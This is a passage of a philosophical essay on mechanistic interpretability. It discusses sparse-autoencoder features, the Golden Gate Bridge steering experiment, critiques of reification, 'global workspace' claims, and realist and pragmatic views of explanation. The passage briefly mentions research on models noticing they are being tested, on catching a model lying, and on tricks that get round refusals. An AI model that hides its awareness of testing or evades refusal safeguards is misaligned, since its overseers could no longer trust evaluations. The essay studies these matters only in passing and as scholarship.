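Such features can still be useful. If the network treats all blue eggs alike, a researcher can test one group at a time instead of every possible picture, much as programmers test one case of each kind. On this view, features range from single memorised examples, through groups of similar cases, to the primitives of the computation. People argue about features partly because they are thinking of different parts of this range. Researchers have identified primitives with confidence only in toy models trained on simple algorithmic tasks.

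The critics also point out that some parts of a computation can't be interpreted in terms of its input. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, but no kind of text corresponds to "the counter is at 7". If a network had such a part, it would be hard to label with the usual method, which looks only at the texts that activate a feature.

A more fundamental objection comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who denied that a system must explicitly represent everything it knows. A chess program may choose one move over another after searching thousands of continuations. In a sense it knows that the move is better, but the only record of why may be the whole search. Explicit representations also have to stop somewhere. If a network recognises Arabic because it has an Arabic feature, we still need to explain how the feature detects Arabic, and the explanation can't always be another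 feature.

The hypothesis that networks compute with directions is arguably hard to test, because a network that uses directions no person could understand might look just like one that uses none. Critics answer that a structure counts against the hypothesis if it clearly contributes to the computation but is not a single direction. The circles that models use to represent days and numbers seem to be such structures. A defender can widen the definition of "feature" to include circles, but each widening makes the hypothesis harder to refute.

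Another reply compares features to the "holes" that physicists use to explain semiconductors. A hole is a missing electron, but physicists treat it as a positively charged particle because that is easier than following all the other electrons. This is a respectable case of reification in Weiskopf's sense. The comparison supports using features as a convenient way to describe a network, which the critics mostly accept, but not the idea that a complete list of features would fully explain how the network works.

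### False sketches, artefacts and functional divisions

An explanation that names a feature or algorithm matching no part of the network may be a false sketch, an artefact of the method, or a functional division that cuts across the network's parts. Weiskopf's argument for functional abstraction applies only to the third case.

The claim that Haiku carries the one is a false sketch, which no added detail could make true. Weiskopf defends some components that match nothing, such as JIM's fast enabling links, but modellers include those knowingly, to make a model work. People who claim that Haiku carries the one are mistaken about how it adds. The label "references to coffee" on the "coff" feature is a smaller mistake of the same kind, since the feature exists and only its description is wrong.

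An explanation is an artefact when it reflects the text or the researchers' tools more than anything the network has learned. If someone finds a "sentiment component" in BERT and finds an equally good one after randomising the weights, there was no learned component to describe. Weiskopf's defence does not apply to such an explanation, because he requires a model to capture part of the system's causal structure.

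The types of rule in the bag of heuristics come closer to what Weiskopf has in mind. Units of one type are scattered over many layers, and a single unit can belong to several types, so the types don't correspond to separate sets of units. Researchers can still use the types to predict which sums the network will do worse on when they silence one. A mechanist could call each scattered group a distributed component, as with the phonological loop. That reply is harder to make about the chess program. Someone might explain that the program chose a move because it protects the queen, and correctly predict that it would choose differently if the queen were elsewhere, even though no group of parts in the program represents that reason.

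Features that change from one autoencoder to the next are hard to classify under any of these headings. Each direction is an artefact of the autoencoder's random starting weights, but the region that contains it may well be a component of the network.

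## The charge that interpretability mistakes statistical summaries for things

If a feature can disappear when somebody retrains the autoencoder, perhaps researchers have only named a pattern in their own statistics. Leif Weatherby, Tyler Shoemaker and Benjamin Recht make this charge in *Reify This* (2026), an essay in The Ideas Letter. Weatherby and Shoemaker study language and culture, and Recht is a professor of electrical engineering and computer science. They think interpretability researchers are reifying features, or mistaking statistical summaries for things, as psychologists once did with intelligence.

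### Gould on general intelligence

The essay is modelled on *The Mismeasure of Man*, in which the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould criticised early twentieth-century psychologists such as Charles Spearman and Cyril Burt. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Spearman and Burt used factor analysis, which replaces many correlated scores with a few summary numbers. They called the main summary g, for general intelligence, and took it to be something inside people that causes their scores.

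A simple case shows why this doesn't follow. Suppose there are ten tests and every pair has the same correlation, r. The best single summary then accounts for this share of the variation in scores:

share = (1 + 9r) / 10

If r is 0.5, the share is 55%, but this doesn't show that one ability lies behind all ten tests. Suppose people have a thousand unrelated skills, and each test draws on a random half of them. Any two tests then have about 250 of their 500 skills in common, which also gives a correlation of about 0.5. The summary is just as good, although only about one of the thousand skills contributes to every test.

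Weatherby, Shoemaker and Recht add that one could extract such a summary from data about oak trees, boat speeds, cat whiskers and film reviews. They quote the psychologist Paul Meehl's remark that "everything is correlated with everything". This is true, but if the correlation r were close to zero, the summary would account for little more than 10% of the variation, which is no better than picking one variable. A large factor shows that the scores are related, but not why they are related.

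On this account, the mistake is to name the factor and then treat the name as a cause. Someone who says a pupil does well on tests because of a high g is explaining the scores with a summary of those scores, much as Molière's doctors said opium causes sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". Gould also thought the mistake had done harm, because psychologists who believed g was a thing in the body could present social inequalities as innate.

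### The Golden Gate Bridge experiment

Weatherby and colleagues see the same steps in an experiment that Anthropic published in May 2024. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) tested whether sparse autoencoders, which had worked on very small language models, would also work on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. The researchers recorded activations halfway through the model and trained three autoencoders on them, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token, and the autoencoders accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations. In the largest autoencoder, about 65% of the features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left roughly 12 million features that were.

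One of these features responded most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. The researchers had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well about 1,000 of the feature's activations matched this description, from 0 for irrelevant text to 3 for a clean match. The strongest activations matched well, while some weaker ones occurred on mentions of similar bridges and other tourist attractions. The feature also responded to photographs of the bridge, although the researchers trained the autoencoder only on text.

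They then held the feature at ten times its highest recorded value, whatever the model was reading. If x is the layer's normal activation vector, f the feature's normal activity, d its direction and v the chosen value, the altered vector is

x′ = x + (v − f)d

Everything else in the layer stays the same. When the researchers asked the altered model what it was, it answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

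### Extraction and labelling

The comparison with factor analysis fits feature extraction well. An autoencoder always returns a list of features, even for a network with random weights, and the list depends on the autoencoder's size. Templeton and colleagues found one feature for San Francisco in the smallest autoencoder, two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. The list also depends on how often a topic comes up in the text. Claude could name every London borough, but the largest autoencoder had features for only about 60% of them. Chemical elements that were mentioned often nearly always had their own feature, while rarely mentioned ones usually did not. The researchers accept that they have no direct measure of success and that their training objective is only a proxy for what they want.

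The essay mainly objects to the labels. Spearman and Burt at least had to interpret their factors themselves, whereas interpretability researchers leave much of this work to language models, a practice Weatherby and colleagues call "automated reification". They give examples from later experiments by other teams, such as the label "numeric values and related words" on the sentence "Homer takes us on an epic journey". They also say there are hundreds or thousands of senseless texts for every clean example, but give no count. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that just under half of the units in the Anthropic work are interpretable, and notes that Claude's role as interpreter complicates even that figure.

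This objection is weaker for the bridge feature than for most others, because anyone can read the passages that activate it and see that they mention the bridge. Templeton and colleagues also checked a number of the model's scores by hand, but nobody can check 12 million features in these ways.

A label can mislead even when it fits the strongest examples. The post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that the text usually has nothing to do with the bridge when the bridge feature is active. Templeton and colleagues reply that strong activations have the most influence on what the model does. They suggest that weak ones may reflect low confidence, related ideas or flaws in the autoencoder. But a commenter on the same post observed that a later part of the network could combine a weak bridge signal with something else. The label would not help explain that part.

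### What steering adds

The comparison is much less convincing once researchers intervene. Spearman and Burt could not raise someone's g, leave the rest of the person unchanged and see what happened to the scores, but Templeton and colleagues could do the equivalent with the bridge feature. They labeled the feature by looking only at what activates it, then tested the label on prompts where the feature was normally inactive. The model produced text about that particular bridge, which there would have been little reason to expect if the feature merely summarized the data.

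The researchers anticipate much of the charge in their paper. They write that a feature could respond consistently to something and still have no function, which is why they use steering as well as examples. Weatherby and colleagues describe the steering result but regard it as a step towards controlling the model, not as real interpretation. A mechanist would find it hard to separate control from interpretation, because half of Craver's test for a component is to manipulate the part and observe the whole.

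Still, steering is better evidence that a direction has an effect than that its label is right. When Templeton and colleagues held a feature for transport infrastructure at five times its maximum, the model also mentioned a bridge where it otherwise would not have. A direction that makes a model mention bridges could therefore fit more than one label. A direction that only raised the score of the words "Golden Gate" could also make a model talk about the bridge, even if the model never used that direction when reading about it.

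The size of the change is another difficulty. The researchers usually had to push a feature beyond its highest observed value, perhaps because related features normally rise together and they were changing only one. At around a hundred times that maximum, the model tended to produce nonsense. So a result at ten times the maximum is weak evidence of what the feature does at ordinary values.

Removing features avoids this problem. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude the sentence "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", which it completes with "Sacramento", and switched off each active feature in turn. The five with the largest effect were features for Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. The researchers then asked about the biggest rival of Bryant's team. The Bryant and Lakers features still mattered, but those for California and Los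 Angeles had little effect, as one would expect if the features' labels were roughly right.

The researchers call this example somewhat cherry-picked, and for other prompts they found less informative features. The example also shows that a feature's activity can be a misleading guide to its effect. The California feature was the 97th most active on the Bryant prompt, and only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effects.

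Researchers can also use experiments to correct a label. One feature was active on a misspelled variable name in a program, so it might have represented typing errors, but it was not active on a similar error in ordinary English and was active on other programming mistakes, such as dividing by zero. The researchers concluded that it represented errors in code. When they increased its activation, the model produced an error message for a correct program. When they set its activation far below zero on a faulty program, the model gave the output the program would have produced without the fault. Someone could still propose a better label, but it would have to account for both results.

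None of this settles whether the bridge feature is a concept. In *Golden Gate Claude*, a post for general readers, Anthropic wrote of finding millions of concepts in Claude's "mind". But according to the paper's abstract, the team lacks rigorous ways to evaluate whether the features capture the model's computations. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* treats "feature" as a more neutral term than "concept", since some interpretable units may not be concepts. Having the concept of a bridge plausibly involves being able to use it in many different inferences, and making the model talk about one bridge doesn't test that ability.

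### Emotions and introspection

The bridge label refers to what a text is about, whereas a psychological label such as "fear" may describe the model itself, which is a much stronger claim. In remarks at the Vatican on 25 May about Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Chris Olah said that researchers had found evidence of introspection in models, as well as internal states that "functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and unease". He added, "I don't know what that means".

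The word "functionally" limits the claim. A state functionally mirrors fear if its causes and effects are like those of fear, whether or not it feels like anything. Weatherby and colleagues answer that no one would say a novel creates functional emotions. The comparison is poor because a printed novel has no internal states that an experimenter could change to see the effect on the next sentence.

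But the comparison with fiction does raise a problem, because a model that has learned from human writing has to represent the emotions of the people it reads about. Olah described building these systems as a little like bringing a fictional character to life. In one of the 2024 experiments, John says he wants to be alone, and the model has to complete "John feels". A feature for sadness was active and helped produce the word "sad". The obvious reading is that the model represented John's sadness, not that the model was sad.

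Templeton and colleagues noticed the same ambiguity when they asked the model about itself. Questions such as "How do you feel?" activated features for robots, ghosts, emotions and artificial intelligence becoming self-aware. They warned that a model might use its emotion features to tell someone that it has no emotions. To call a state the model's own fear, researchers would need to show that it affects the model's behavior the way fear affects people's, even when no character in the text is afraid.

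### The "global workspace"

Anthropic has since given an internal structure a much more ambitious name. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) takes the name from global workspace theory in neuroscience. According to this theory, the brain has many specialised processes that run without our awareness, and information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace that many of these processes can read from.

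The researchers looked for directions that make a model more likely to say a given word, either immediately or later. They estimated the effect of small changes to a layer's activations and averaged it over a thousand prompts. For a word w, this gives a vector j_w such that, if one changes the activations by a small amount Δh,

average change in the score of w ≈ j_w · Δh

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The researchers call activations made from a small number of these vectors the J-space, after the Jacobian, which they average. The J-space part of an activation accounted for at most 10% of the variation.

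They tested its role by replacing one word's vector with another's in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model normally gives 8 as the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. Replacing the "spider" vector with the "ant" vector changed its answer to 6, although neither word appeared in the prompt or the answer. Across 50 questions that needed a similar unstated step, these replacements produced the expected new answer 70% of the time.

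Other tasks did not depend on the J-space in this way. After reading a Spanish passage, the model named Gabriel García Márquez as an author who wrote in the passage's language. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space, the model named Victor Hugo instead, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

The essay's objections to autoencoders mostly don't apply here. The researchers found the directions through their effects on the output, and each direction comes with a word from the model's vocabulary, so no language model has to label it. Calling the whole collection a workspace is the doubtful step.

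Part of what the name "workspace" seems to explain is true by construction. The researchers chose the vectors because they affect the model's output, so saying that the model can report a thought because the thought is in the workspace explains very little. They acknowledge that some connection with speech was to be expected. But the method didn't guarantee that the same vectors would matter for unstated steps in reasoning, so that is a real finding. The claim that the workspace handles flexible tasks and not automatic ones needs similar care. The researchers suggest that one could define a task as automatic if it doesn't need the J-space, which would make the claim true by definition.

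The name can also be useful for suggesting experiments, even if the model's resemblance to the brain turns out to be partial. In one version of the theory, a stimulus enters the brain's workspace abruptly and a single interpretation wins. The researchers therefore gave the model an artificial blend of two countries' names. In early layers the activations followed the proportions of the blend, but from a little over a third of the way through the model they settled close to one country or the other.

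Gurnee and colleagues say that the match with global workspace theory is partial. They take no position on whether models have subjective experience and don't claim to have found the whole architecture that the theory ascribes to the brain. A language model has no obvious separate input processors, and information in the J-space spreads forward through the layers instead of circulating in loops. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, report that the team was still revising the paper during their exchanges, partly in response to their questions. Someone who sees only the title of Anthropic's post for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), or its opening discussion of conscious thought in people, could easily miss these qualifications.

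Two results in the paper show how much a psychological name can add to a measurement. When the researchers suppressed part of the J-space while models described their own stream of consciousness, the descriptions became more mechanical and detached. The same thing happened when the models described someone opening a letter from a person they had not heard from in years, so the first result alone does not show that the researchers had interfered with the models' experience. The researchers conclude that the J-space supports vivid reports of experience, whoever the reports are about.

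The other result concerns introspection. The researchers told the model not to think about something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while it copied out an unrelated sentence. The forbidden word usually appeared in the J-space anyway. "Damn" also appeared in 82% of trials, and words beginning with "fail" in 93%. Neither appeared when the model was told to think about the bridge. Gurnee and colleagues tentatively call this a trace of metacognition, meaning that the model is assessing its own thinking. They add that they haven't shown the words to be a response to the failure itself. The instruction alone might have produced them, in which case "metacognition" would be the wrong name.

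### Reification as a technique and as an error

Weatherby and colleagues use "reification" for an error like the belief in g, not for the modelling technique that Weiskopf defends. The bridge direction is not a clear case of either. It is fixed for a given autoencoder, and pushing the model's activations along it has a consistent effect, so the name refers to something in the model, even if "concept" overstates what it is. The workspace is closer to reification in Weiskopf's sense. "Workspace" suggests a place where a model puts its thoughts, but the J-space is a set of possible activations, with no units of its own. Its vectors also overlap, so one activation can be divided among them in many ways. Gurnee and colleagues can still use the workspace to predict the results of swaps, which is the kind of success Weiskopf asks for. That would not satisfy Weatherby and colleagues, because a model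 can predict well while its name leads people to believe in something more.

Weatherby and colleagues eventually favor the philosopher György Lukács's account of reification over Gould's. Gould thought that people could correct the mistake about intelligence if they stopped believing in g. For Lukács, reification was a real feature of capitalism, because factories and markets turn people's work into a thing to be bought and sold, whatever anyone believes. They claim that language models change the forming of ideas in a similar way, because the models can supply a plausible connection for almost any thought. Their example is Allan Brooks, who became convinced during a three-week conversation with ChatGPT that he had invented a new field of mathematics.

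This larger argument is about what chatbots do to their users and to society. Whether it is right does not depend on how many of the features that Anthropic has named are real components of Claude.

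## Whether a useful explanation must name real parts

Gurnee and colleagues could predict the effects of swaps by describing a workspace in the model, although the word may suggest something the model does not contain. In a simpler case, the chair network is said to compare each photograph with a stored, viewpoint-free chair shape. Suppose this explanation correctly predicts 95% of the network's labels for new photographs, but researchers search the network thoroughly and find nothing that works like a stored shape. Whether they should keep the explanation depends on what they think explanations are for.

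### Explanations that are already in the network

Ayonrinde and Jaburi are realists whose Explanatory View Hypothesis holds that a trained network contains an explanation of its own behaviour that researchers can extract. They argue that a network that handles new cases well must have picked up regularities in its training data, and that the internal structure responsible for this is the reason for its outputs. They use the term "ur-explanation" for the ideal description of that structure over a given range of inputs.

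An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that it also predicts the activations at each layer. The stored shape predicts the network's outputs well but not its activations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also require explanations in mechanistic interpretability to be "ontic", which means they must refer to real things. For example, the explanation that the aether pushed a bottle and the bottle pushed a pen off a desk describes a chain of causes, but it isn't ontic because there is no aether.

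By this standard, the stored shape has no place in a mechanistic explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi still accept that an explanation can provide useful rules of thumb without being ontic, and they don't use "mechanistic" as a term of praise.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi base their main argument on Putnam's defense of realism, which holds that the success of scientific theories would be a miracle if the theories were far from the truth. They first apply this reasoning to networks, arguing that a network's success on new cases would be a miracle if its representations corresponded to nothing in the world. They then apply it to explanations of networks. If a researcher's explanation accurately predicts the activations at every layer, and the activations pass Harding's three tests for representation, they argue that it would be a remarkable coincidence if the explanation were not roughly the network's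 own.

The argument works only if false explanations rarely succeed. Let p be the share of proposed explanations that are true, and q the chance that a false one passes the tests. If true explanations always pass, then

share of passing explanations that are true = p / (p + (1 − p)q)

Suppose 10% of candidate explanations are true and all the true ones pass the test. If 1% of the false ones also pass, about 92% of the explanations that pass are true. If 90% of the false ones pass, only 11% are, so passing is almost no evidence that an explanation is true. Allowing unrestricted maps between algorithm and network pushes the pass rate for false explanations close to 100%. Ayonrinde and Jaburi ask for more than matching outputs, which should keep that rate low, but they acknowledge that the statistical tests researchers use may be too weak.

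Ayonrinde and Jaburi also claim that the ur-explanation is unique, but their argument does not establish this. A network's success may show that it has some useful structure, but not that there is only one correct way to describe it. Realism also does not guarantee a tidy explanation. They accept that an ur-explanation may consist of memorised answers or a collection of faulty rules of thumb.

Some recent work may help the realist. Nick Cammarata, who had sorted the curve images by hand and now works at Goodfire, argues that a network's own units are its legible parts. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes Cammarata's estimate from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, often with small related offshoots. If so, researchers can divide the model into meaningful parts without an autoencoder, whose features may change when they retrain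 it. Mowshowitz considers the work important but warns against comparing the 90% directly with an earlier figure of 1.7%. Even if every unit had one clear job, a capacity such as abstracting from pose might involve thousands of units and correspond to no particular group of them.

### More than one way to divide a network

Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that the best explanation depends partly on who wants it and why. Someone who has to guarantee that a model is safe needs a more precise account than someone who wants to steer it roughly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that one can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision, and add that one must also choose how to measure precision. Researchers make a similar choice when they train a sparse autoencoder, because doing so commits them to the theory that features are directions and that few are active at once.

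Williams and colleagues go further and question whether a network has a single correct division into parts, which they call the "One True Decomposition". A larger autoencoder produces more features, and finer ones, as when one San Francisco feature became eleven. Researchers often see this as a problem, but Williams and colleagues reply that it is a problem only for people who assume that a single list of features must be correct.

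Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs, cells and molecules without assuming that there is one correct level of description. They can describe the firing of a nerve cell as a single activity or as the activity of many ion channels, and neither description is more real or more mechanistic than the other. Williams and colleagues therefore want researchers to judge a decomposition of a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. The best decomposition for controlling a model's outputs may not be the best for detecting deception.

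The comparison with biology has a weakness. Ion channels are parts of the cell, so the two descriptions of firing fit together, but two lists of features may cut across each other. In the two-unit layer described earlier, one unit registers colour and the other shape. A blue egg has the vector (1, 1), which a researcher can write in terms of properties or whole objects:

1 × "blue" + 1 × "egg" = √2 × "blue egg"

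Anyone can translate between these descriptions, so neither is false. But suppose a larger network handled ten colours and ten shapes in the same way. A list of properties would need 20 features, while a list of objects would need 100. A researcher could also use the list of properties to predict how the network would treat a green pyramid, even if it had never been trained on one. A pluralist can accept this and still prefer the list of objects for checking cases one by one. A realist would answer that the prediction succeeds because the network computes with properties.

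Pluralism about decompositions gives researchers a reason to try other ways of dividing the chair network before they give up on the stored shape. If every division fails, pluralism is no reason to keep the shape, because Williams and colleagues still want the parts in an explanation to support intervention.

### Patterns that compress and predict

In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett offered a standard for what is real that does not mention parts. Data contain a pattern if some description of them is shorter than a list of every item. The description can have errors, as long as it is still shorter than the list once the corrections are added.

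Suppose the chair network has labelled 10,000 photographs, half of them as chairs. Listing the labels takes 10,000 bits. If it takes L bits to state an explanation, and the explanation gets a fraction e of the labels wrong, then the explanation and its corrections together take about

L + 10,000 × h(e) bits, where h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂ (1 − e)

The stored shape gets 5% of the labels wrong, so the corrections take about 2,860 bits. If stating the explanation takes 2,000 bits, the total is under half the length of the list. A more detailed explanation that took 5,000 bits to state and got 1% wrong would need about 5,800 bits in all. Both save space, so both describe real patterns in the labels. Dennett accepted that two people can see different patterns in the same data with no further fact to settle who is right.

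One of Dennett's examples is the Game of Life, a grid of squares that turn on or off at each step depending on their neighbours. A pattern of five "on" squares, called a glider, moves diagonally across the grid by one square every four steps. People who think in terms of gliders can predict what will happen much faster than people who apply the rule to every square. The glider resembles Weiskopf's reified components because it is a lasting, moving object in a system whose parts stay where they are. A mechanist could still accept it as a distributed part, since one can erase a glider and see what changes.

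But Spearman's g would also count as real, because it summarises test scores and helps to predict them. Compression can show that a pattern is more than noise, but not what produces it.

"Haiku adds" is a very short description of millions of answers. "Haiku adds by carrying the one" is longer, predicts the answers no better, and makes wrong predictions about interventions. On Dennett's view, addition is a real pattern in what Haiku does, but its answers give us no reason to posit carrying. The stored shape would likewise be a real pattern in the chair network's labels, without being a thing inside the network.

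### Keeping the structure and dropping the parts

A structuralist might save more of the explanation. Structural realists such as John Worrall point out that physicists have often abandoned the objects in a theory but kept its equations. For example, physicists still use Fresnel's equations for the reflection of light, though they no longer believe in the aether that was supposed to carry it. Similarly, retraining an autoencoder often changes the individual directions of its features, but the regions they divide tend to reappear.

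A structuralist would therefore ask whether the relations in the explanation hold. If the network's score for "chair" rises with a photograph's similarity to ordinary chairs, and hardly depends on the camera angle, the explanation gets something right about the network. The shape was only a convenient way of describing those relations. Joshi and colleagues make a similar comparison with Cartesian and polar coordinates, which describe the same geometry although neither is part of the plane.

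In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman objected to Bertrand Russell's version of structuralism. If we claim only that some things stand in relations with a certain structure, the claim is almost empty, because any collection with enough members has such relations. The theorem about unrestricted maps raises much the same problem for networks, so structuralists have to say which relations count. Joshi and colleagues answer in terms of what researchers can do to a system, and hold that researchers can claim only the structure their experiments can reveal. For example, two iron filings, one of them magnetised, look and weigh the same, and the difference shows only when someone brings a magnet near.

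Researchers may hold views of this kind without stating them. Culcu (2025), in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, sorts authors by whether they treat units and features as things in their own right, whether they think structure is found or imposed, and, if found, whether it belongs to the data or to abstract mathematics. This gives four positions:

| Position | View of the structure in a network | Papers |
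|---|---|---|
| Structural realism | It exists in nature, and researchers discover it | 0 |
| Structural idealism | People impose it to organise experience and make predictions | 3 |
| Eliminative structuralism | Only structure exists, and units and features are just nodes in it | 1 |
| Non-eliminative structuralism | It is an abstract mathematical object, and its position in that object defines each unit or feature | 1 |

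Culcu concludes that the field overwhelmingly treats networks as tools for constructing useful representations. Five papers, all classified by one person, cannot support this. If 40% of the literature were realist, five papers picked at random would still include no realist ones about 8% of the time. Culcu also didn't pick the papers at random, but chose them partly for being accessible to a single reader. They include general discussions of interpretability, such as Zachary Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, but none of the experiments on circuits or autoencoders. Ayonrinde and Jaburi write of "uncovering" explanations, so they would count as thinking that structure is found rather than constructed.

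The framework's questions are more useful than its percentages. Researchers may describe the same experiment by saying that an autoencoder "discovered" a feature or that it "constructed" one, but only "discovered" implies that the feature already existed in the network.

### Judging an explanation by its use

Pragmatists judge an explanation by the prediction and control it provides. The philosophers William James and John Dewey held that the meaning of an idea lies in the difference it makes in practice. A pragmatist would keep the stored shape as long as it helped people predict the network's labels, whether or not the network contained it.

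Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved in this direction in 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post by team lead Neel Nanda and several colleagues, describes "a strategic pivot over the past year, from ambitious reverse-engineering". The team now measures progress on proxy tasks, which have measurable results and stand in for a larger safety goal. It first tries simple methods, such as prompting the model, steering it or reading its written reasoning, and develops more complicated ones only if those fail. Researchers can still follow their curiosity, but the post recommends limiting the time they spend and checking what they find on a proxy task.

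In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) supported the pivot by citing Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet could tell that researchers were testing it, in which simple steering worked better than complex methods. Nanda was blunter in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*: "This idea that we could fully understand the model hasn't really panned out."

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduced a tool that turns activations into text. According to the post, the company had learned a great deal from sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs, but the outputs of these tools were still complex and needed interpreting. The post describes activations as numbers that "encode Claude's thoughts". "Encode" is one of Craver's filler terms, and here it stands in for what a mechanist would want to explain.

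Neither Google DeepMind's pivot nor Anthropic's new tool resolves the philosophical question. A researcher can believe that every network has exactly one correct explanation and still decide that finding it would take too long. Nanda's remark is about what people can achieve, and Anthropic's complaint about its earlier tools is that their outputs are hard to read. Neither implies that a useful explanation is true, or that its truth doesn't matter. The difficulties Nanda's team has had over a few years are evidence against Ayonrinde and Jaburi's hope that people can understand most of what a network does, but they don't refute it.

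The best reason for using proxy tasks is that interpretability researchers can easily fool themselves. Features of random networks can get good interpretability scores, but a method that has to catch a model lying can fail visibly. The post *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that this standard favours whatever beats methods that ignore the model's internals over work that leads to understanding. It argues that tools that turn activations into text fail on both counts, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and the tool may invent thoughts the model did not have.

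Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, defend a more thorough pragmatism. They argue that people who look inside a language model bring in their own abstractions and then mistake them for the model's. For them, a system is explainable if people can use it to check, coordinate and correct what is going on. They imagine a clinic that scores patients with chest pain to decide who should see a heart specialist the same day:

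score = 1 (abnormal heart trace) + 1 (raised troponin) + 0.5 (over 65) − 1 (clear non-cardiac cause)

Troponin is a protein that leaks into the blood when the heart is damaged. A patient over 65 with an abnormal heart trace scores 1.5, below the threshold of 2 for seeing the specialist. If a blood test then shows raised troponin, the score rises to 2.5 and the patient goes to the specialist. The staff can see that the troponin result changed the decision. A chatbot with the same information gives fluent reasons, but doesn't give a definite answer about what would happen if only the troponin result were different.

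The example shows how much people gain from an explanation they can act on, but it does not show that such an explanation can be useful without naming real parts. The staff cite the same terms that the clinic's rule adds up, and they can rely on the explanation because it matches the mechanism exactly.

### What success on one task licenses

Joshi and colleagues argue that pragmatists can't avoid questions about what is inside a model. Success on a proxy task matters only if it carries over to the real goal, and it may not if several internal explanations fit the proxy equally well. Suppose a probe identifies chairs in a set of photographs by responding to indoor scenes. It works perfectly on those photographs but fails on a deckchair at the beach. Joshi and colleagues cite similar failures in real systems, including edits to a model's knowledge that stop working when someone rephrases the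 question, and probes built on autoencoder features that fail on new kinds of data.

To match claims to evidence, they use a ladder of three kinds of causal question from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Their example is a language model that refuses harmful requests, where h stands for the activations of one layer:

- **Association:** do the activations differ between prompts that the model refuses and prompts that it answers? If P(refusal | h) differs from P(refusal), a researcher can read refusal off the layer. The layer might still have no effect on refusal, because something earlier in the model could cause both.
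- **Intervention:** does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? Here the researcher compares P(refusal | do(h = h′)) with P(refusal), where "do" means setting the activations to h′. A difference does not show that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the change would work against new tricks for getting round refusals.
- **Counterfactual:** the model answered one particular harmful prompt. Would it have refused that prompt if the activations had been different?

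An intervention's average effect doesn't determine its effect on each prompt. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 harmful prompts, and 80 after an intervention. The intervention may have added 20 refusals and changed nothing else. Or it may have made the model refuse all 40 prompts it used to answer, and answer 20 it used to refuse. The average effect is the same in both cases, but the difference would matter a great deal to someone relying on the intervention for safety.

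Joshi and colleagues say that counterfactual claims are largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, which seems too pessimistic for the example. A researcher can run the same prompt twice, changing only the activations, and see whether the model refuses, whereas a doctor cannot both give and withhold a drug on the same occasion. The remaining difficulty is deciding which change corresponds to the claim. "Without its refusal feature, the model would have answered" could mean setting the feature to zero, to its average, or to its value on a harmless prompt, and these may give different results.

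A pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers found that readers could take about half the claims to mean more than the evidence supported. The figure depends on how one reads certain verbs. The study treated "encodes", for example, as possibly having a counterfactual meaning, though many researchers may use it only to mean that a probe can read something off the activations.

Their objection does not require realism about parts. They say that experiments identify structure shared by every explanation consistent with the evidence, and they take no position on whether the things in those explanations exist. A pragmatist can therefore accept the objection and either make narrower claims or test on more varied cases. The stored shape's 95% success would justify relying on it for photographs like those already tested, but not for predictions about chairs photographed from the ceiling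 or about what the network would do if someone removed one of its directions.
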